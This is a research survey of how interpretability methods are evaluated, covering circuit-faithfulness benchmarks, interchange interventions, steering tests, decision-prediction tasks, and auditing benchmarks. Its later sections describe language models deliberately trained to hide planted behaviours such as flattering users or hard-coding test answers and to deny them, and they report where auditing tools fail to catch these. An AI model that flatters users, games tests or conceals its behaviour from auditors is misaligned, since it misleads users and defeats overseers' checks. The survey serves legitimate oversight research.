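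Exact edge patching measures the effect of patching each connection, which EAP only estimates from gradients. It was the best method on GPT-2, but it did much worse than EAP on Qwen-2.5 and worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together. For example, if two connections carry the same information and either is enough to produce the output, patching one alone changes nothing, so both score zero, although patching both would ruin the output.

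The second explanation can't account for the gap between the two methods, because EAP also treats each connection separately. Using few examples could make the ranking noisy, but noise should push AUROC towards 0.5, not down to 0.28. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so the scores contained some information about the planted circuit. The result shows that a good CMD doesn't guarantee a good match to a known mechanism, but because the benchmark has only one planted circuit, it is little evidence about how often a good CMD occurs with a poor match.

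The benchmark also favours methods that ablate the same way its test does. On GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used activations from the counterfactual input and 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses counterfactual inputs. On the known circuit, however, the version with averages was slightly better (0.78 against 0.73). Han and colleagues found the same pattern in attribution methods, which did best on tests that altered inputs as the methods themselves do.

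A fixed test saves later researchers from rebuilding the comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG with RelP, an existing attribution rule. It ran both modified methods on Llama 3.1 with three random seeds and compared the results with the benchmark's published scores. It concludes that RelP works well for connections between large components as well as for fine-grained features.

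### Whether the more faithful circuit is the better one

Researchers use faithfulness to choose which circuit to report. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it leads them to the better of two circuits of equal size. Their main faithfulness score is

F(C) = −average over prompts of KL(model's probabilities ‖ circuit's probabilities)

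KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as the two differ more. To judge which circuit was better, they counted how often each circuit's top answer matched the intact model's on a separate set of prompts. For one task, which asks for a later year, they counted valid answers instead. They call a pair of circuits misranked if F is higher for the circuit with the lower count.

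They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained models. The replacement activations came from other prompts, a procedure known as resampling:

| Method that found both circuits | Misranked pairs | Average loss in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

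Their explanation is that the components in a circuit still take input from components outside it. Replacing those signals makes the circuit compute under unusual conditions, which may disrupt one circuit less than another. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals without changing the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

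This is good evidence that the replaced signals can decide the ranking, but weaker evidence that they made it wrong, because the search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and needed only one to work. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and see how often it reverses them. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not compute itself.

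A more basic objection is that their standard for the better circuit also measures agreement with the model under resampling. In the table above, the unusual conditions therefore affect both the score and the standard, which differ in their prompts and measure. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. Circuit A gives them 49% and 51%, and circuit B gives them 90% and 10%. KL divergence is about 0.001 for A and 0.49 for B, so A matches the model's probabilities far more closely, but only B gives the model's top answer. Calling A the worse circuit assumes that the top answer matters more than the probabilities.

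Many of the losses are also small. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts with three replacements each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point loss is three answers out of 300. Setting the signals to zero instead of resampling them raised the misranking rates to between 38% and 44%, but those rates were still measured against a standard that used resampling. An analyst who took zero ablation as the standard could use the same data to conclude that resampling misranks.

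The problem remains after these deductions. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by replacing parts of published ones with other parts of the same model. Under resampling, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings in pretrained models involved a loss of at least five points of agreement, which is too large to attribute to a handful of prompts. They accept that their standard is about behaviour and that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. Any behavioural standard would face a version of this objection, because running a circuit requires substituting something for the rest of the network.

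### Interchange intervention accuracy

The tests so far measure whether a set of parts can perform a task. A researcher may instead claim that particular features hold a particular variable, such as whether to carry a one when the model adds two numbers. The benchmark tests such claims with interchange interventions, which Gupta and colleagues used for training.

Take 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The base needs a carry and the source doesn't. If we run the school method on the base but use the carry from the source, it returns 32 instead of 42. We then run the network on 17 + 25, setting the proposed features to the values they have on 30 + 47. If the network also answers 32, the pair counts as a success. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successes:

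IIA = (pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs)

Neurons, SAE features and subspaces can all hold a variable, so this test puts methods with very different outputs on one scale. These are some of Mueller and colleagues' results in percent, averaged over layers:

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, Gemma-2 | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
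| Position of the right option, Llama-3.1 | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

The methods in the middle two columns use a learned mask to select which neurons or features to swap. The last column shows the score from swapping everything at that point in the network, which is how well a method can do without isolating the variable.

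DAS usually scores highest, as we would expect, because it searches for directions that score well on this measure. More surprisingly, SAE features do no better than the neurons they are meant to improve on.

The finding applies only to variables that someone has named in advance. SAE training rewards features that reconstruct activations sparsely, and "the right option is third" may not be such a feature. The mask was also trained on only about 100 examples in the multiple-choice task, which could be a handicap when selecting from a very large dictionary. An SAE may still be useful to someone who doesn't know which variables to look for.

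For some variables, the average score over layers is more informative than the best layer's score. If the variable is the answer, swapping the whole vector scores 100% in the best layer, because the vector there already contains the answer.

A later method did improve on SAEs without using the variables to learn its features. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by the region they fall in and by directions that apply within that region. The paper used the benchmark's published code and chose features with the same kind of mask. It claims in the introduction that the method also surpasses supervised ones, but in discussing the results it says only that the method is often competitive with them.

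The carry variable has been difficult to find. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as no better than chance. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for a carry in four-digit sums with a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. The swap produced the right answer on one of 64 new pairs (1.6%) for one checkpoint and on eight (12.5%) for another. These models may add without a carry, or they may have one in a form that DAS, which only rotates the activations, can't isolate.

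### Maps that fit any algorithm

More flexible maps can look for variables in such forms. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on an open competition on the benchmark, in which entries that used non-linear maps brought substantial improvements in finding variables. But a flexible enough map can succeed even when the variable is not there.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task if the map between them is unrestricted. The main conditions are that every layer gives different inputs different activations, that some activation in each layer leads to each possible answer, and that the network is large enough to represent the algorithm.

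The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. If every addition problem has its own activation, the map can relabel the one for 17 + 25 as the pair (carry 1, "17 + 25"), even if the network never computes a carry. Changing the carry to 0 gives (carry 0, "17 + 25"), which no real input produces, so the map can turn this pair back into any unused activation, including one that makes the network output 32. Doing this for every problem gives an IIA of 100%. Even when the map is not a lookup table, exact agreement between two models under intervention does not necessarily show where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

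The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also included models with random weights. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for the sentences with two names on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable records which name is repeated. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA even on models with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did.

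IIA for the non-linear maps was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. In a separate task about whether pairs of objects are equal, IIA for one algorithm never rose above about 50%, which the researchers attribute to the maps being too small. They conclude that causal abstraction, the framework behind IIA, means little without an assumption about how networks store information, and say they know of no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow.

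*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes its significance. It says a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map exists, because we can use the map to control the network's output. A good explanation also has to predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. If a child can tell whether two shapes or two faces match, and we think the child has a general idea of sameness, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A lookup table gives us no basis for predictions about new cases like this. The paper cites work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on unusual versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

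This reply seems right about what to ask for, and it explains why the failure on new names matters. But its claim that even multi-layer reversible networks couldn't learn the required maps understates the practical problem. The claim was true of the one algorithm in the equality task, but maps of exactly this kind reached 100% on the sentences with names. The benchmark has some protection because its private test set for those sentences uses names and objects that aren't in the public data.

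Researchers can also limit how much the map contributes to the score. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) tests a new method on the benchmark's variables, using subspaces the same size as those DAS uses and random subspaces of that size as a control. Matching the size doesn't make the maps equally flexible, though, because a non-linear map into ten dimensions can fit much more than a linear one. A stricter control is to search for the same variable, with the same kind of map, in a copy of the network with random weights. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the linear maps would pass this check, but the most flexible maps would fail because they scored almost as well before the network was trained as after.

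## Comparing methods by a shared task

An SAE feature, a probe's direction and a model's answer to "why did you refuse this loan?" have no common unit. Interchange intervention accuracy can't score the answer either, because a sentence contains nothing to swap into the network. But someone could use any of the three to guess whether the model will refuse the next applicant, and we can count the correct guesses. Researchers who compare methods in this way leave the outputs as they are and measure what a user can do with them:

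score = performance(method, user, task)

The user can be a person, a language model or a simple program. Common tasks are detecting or steering a concept, predicting a model's decisions, and finding a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model.

### Detecting and steering a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested methods on concepts taken from the labels of SAE features, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma language models. In the detection task, a method scores passages by how strongly a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge is present. The result is an AUROC, so random scores would average 0.5. In the steering task, the method has to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f):

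steering score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A model that talks about the bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
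| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe ranked second of twelve methods at detection but eleventh at steering, below even the SAE. The model may not use the direction that a probe finds, so *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, recommends backing up probes with causal tests.

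Detection is a poor test of whether a method reveals anything about the model. Word counts scored 0.914 without using the model, partly because the passages were machine-written and had telltale patterns. How signs are treated may also matter. Gradient times input came last, at 0.246, but reversing its scores would give 0.754, better than an SAE feature chosen by its label.

Wu and colleagues attribute the SAE's poor results partly to its labels, which an automatic system had written. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the SAE feature whose activity best predicted it. After filtering out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored close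 to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still below prompting.

So the original steering score measured both the labels and the SAE. But the comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA was scored on the old concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, and LoRA might have too. Keeping only the best matches also makes the task easier than the one many users face, since someone who wants the model to talk about baseball can't switch to a topic the SAE handles better.

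The same information can help with one task and hurt another. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of features that represent a text's language. These features help make a model answer in Italian, but a search engine that matches texts by meaning across languages works better when they are removed.

### Predicting a model's decisions

Asking a model for its reasons takes little effort, and if the reasons are true, other methods may add little. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields like colour and horsepower. Each model learned its own hidden rule, a decision tree that used one to four of the fields. They trained a third of the models to give their true reasons and a third to give false reasons that named unrelated fields, and did not train the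 rest to give reasons.

The user in this experiment was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 saw ten of the model's decisions, plus the output of one method, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to the other 90 cases. These are the percentages it got right:

| Added to the ten examples | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
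| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way. Asking the model for its reasons ranked first when those reasons were true and last when they were false, and an auditor usually doesn't know which kind of model they have. RelP, an attribution method that modifies the gradient, ranked a close second when the reasons were true and first in the other cases.

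The size of RelP's advantage depends on the task. For models with no training in giving reasons, RelP improved prediction accuracy by 4.7 points over the examples alone. But when Zhong and colleagues scored how well GPT-5.1 identified the fields in the rule, the improvement was 16.8 points. Someone who knows that horsepower matters still needs to know the threshold to predict a decision.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a method can help an ideal user:

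0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new case X, W is the method's output, D is the set of examples and V is the model's stated reason. I is the mutual information between W and Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If I is 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), seeing W improves even a perfect user's accuracy in predicting Y by at most ten percentage points.

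The lower limit is zero because an ideal user can ignore information that doesn't help, though real users sometimes can't. In two of the three groups, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with circuit tracing than with the examples alone, although gaps of this size could be due to chance. A method that fails to help may therefore still contain information that the user couldn't extract. To check, Zhong and colleagues tested whether each method's scores could separate the fields in the rule from the others. The AUROC was above 0.79 for RelP and the gradient but about 0.50 for the SAE, so even a better user probably couldn't have learned much from those SAE scores.

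The choice of user also affects how impressive RelP looks. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples, and let them vote, got 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups. Without access to the inside of the model, it did about as well as RelP on the models with false reasons. The program was given the information that the rule was a decision tree, which helped it on those models about as much as RelP's scores helped GPT-5.1.

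### Finding a planted behaviour

An auditor often doesn't know what to predict, because a model may do something nobody has thought to test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for comparing methods in this situation. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or hard-coding the answers to programming tests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that described it or conversations that showed it, and then trained the models in two ways not to admit to it.

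The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it could also make the target continue raw text, outside the chat format, the rate stayed at about 35%. When a helper model wrote many different texts for the target to continue, the rate rose to 58.0%, the best result for any tool. Both versions gave the same access to the target, but in two-thirds of the runs with the plain version, the investigator never used the tool.

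White-box tools, which read or change the model's activations, helped only on some targets. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four points. Some auditors can't use white-box tools such as SAEs, however accurate the tools are. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), outside auditors generally have only black-box access before a model's release, meaning they can choose its input and read its output.

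The SAE results depended heavily on the investigator. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, SAE features about AI governance raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the SAE gave a good clue by finding features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as investigators become more capable. The ranking of the tools could then change even if the tools stayed the same.

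The score also depends on how researchers planted the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours, including a preference for Italian food, with seven training procedures. Within each group, they tuned the training so that the behaviour appeared about equally often. They also trained "student" models on these models' answers. One tool, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), pointed to the planted behaviour 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the students.

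The procedure that made a behaviour easiest to find varied with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons and raised it in two, although researchers had expected it to make behaviours harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models may be easier to interpret partly because their training data has an unnatural style. If so, a tool can do well by detecting traces of how the behaviour was planted, and those traces might be absent when a behaviour arises in ordinary training.

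### Language models that explain circuits

Another way to see the user's influence is to keep the tools and circuits the same and change only the investigator. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) does this with AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 circuits with 163 labelled components. The circuits come from InterpBench, so the correct answers are known from the programs that the models learned to follow. For example, for the program that calculates the fraction of tokens that are "x", a language model agent should find that the first MLP marks each "x" and that an attention head averages the marks.

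| Measure (0 to 1) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right category for each component | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of each description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right account of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Claude was best at categorizing components and writing code, and Gemini was best at describing what the whole circuit did. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests of its hypotheses, but its code failed most often. Categorization is a fairly easy measure, because 72 of the 163 components belong to the same category, so an agent that always chose that category would score 0.44. The 84 circuits also aren't 84 independent tests, because Tan and colleagues found that many InterpBench models share the same connections.

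For circuits in ordinary language models, the only available answers are usually those that human researchers have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried to reproduce six published analyses with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but they found several reasons to distrust this result:

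- The published answers can be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had described one attention head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but that token got the most attention in only 42% of 150 new examples. An agent that noticed this would lose marks.
- The score ignores how the agent reached its answer. A single request to Claude, with a fixed set of experimental results, did about as well as an agent that designed its own experiments.
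- Claude had memorised at least one answer. Without running any experiments, it could list the heads in GPT-2's circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, along with their roles.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence on that circuit by mixing the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply only when the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent was therefore not relying on memory alone, but either memory or a pattern still visible in the results could explain why it tolerated less shuffling.

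They also propose a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The distance between two heads is

distance = ½ · (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they write)

where each change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's predictions before and after the swap. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings of the heads in GPT-2's circuit scored −0.28, the agent's averaged 0.03 and the human experts' scored 0.21. This measures only the grouping, though. An agent that sorted the heads perfectly and then attached each description to the wrong group would get full marks.

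### Whether a useful explanation is correct

A false explanation can be far more useful than a true one for predicting a model's decisions. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone who has two or more loans and ignores salary. Of 100 test applicants, 40 have low salaries, and 38 of these have at least two loans. Of the 60 with high salaries, only three have that many. Someone who wrongly believes that the model refuses only people with low salaries will correctly predict 38 refusals and 57 approvals, or 95 of the 100 decisions. Someone who has a complete and accurate list of the model's weights, but no computer, will do little better than guessing.

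Better test cases can expose the false explanation. If all the applicants had low salaries and no loans, it would predict every decision incorrectly. A task is therefore stronger evidence of correctness when rival explanations predict different results and the user can work out what each one predicts.

Success at steering has a similar weakness, because a direction can control a model's answer without being how the model normally produces it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by patching one direction in its activations. Part of the direction correlated with the concept but did not affect the output. The other part could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching connected the two, so the edit worked through a route the model had not been using.

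A pragmatist can reply that the goal was always usefulness. Barez and colleagues list "pragmatic interpretability", which aims at measurable safety tasks, as one of six orientations in the field. On this view, an auditor should use whichever tool finds the most hidden behaviours, just as surgeons used anaesthetics before anyone could explain how they worked. This is a good reply when the real task is the same as the test. For example, someone who steers a chatbot and reads its answers every day will notice if the method stops working, and doesn't need a theory of why it works.

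Auditors are in a harder position, because they can't count the behaviours they missed. They have to assume that a tool which finds planted behaviours will also find ones that nobody planted, but the activation oracle's accuracy fell by more than half when only the way the models acquired the behaviour changed. A correct account of the mechanism gives some reason to expect a tool to work on new cases. For example, if the bank attracted low-paid customers without loans, the belief about salaries would stop being useful, but the rule about loans would still hold. So even a pragmatist has a practical reason to care whether an explanation is correct, especially when nobody can check the results later.
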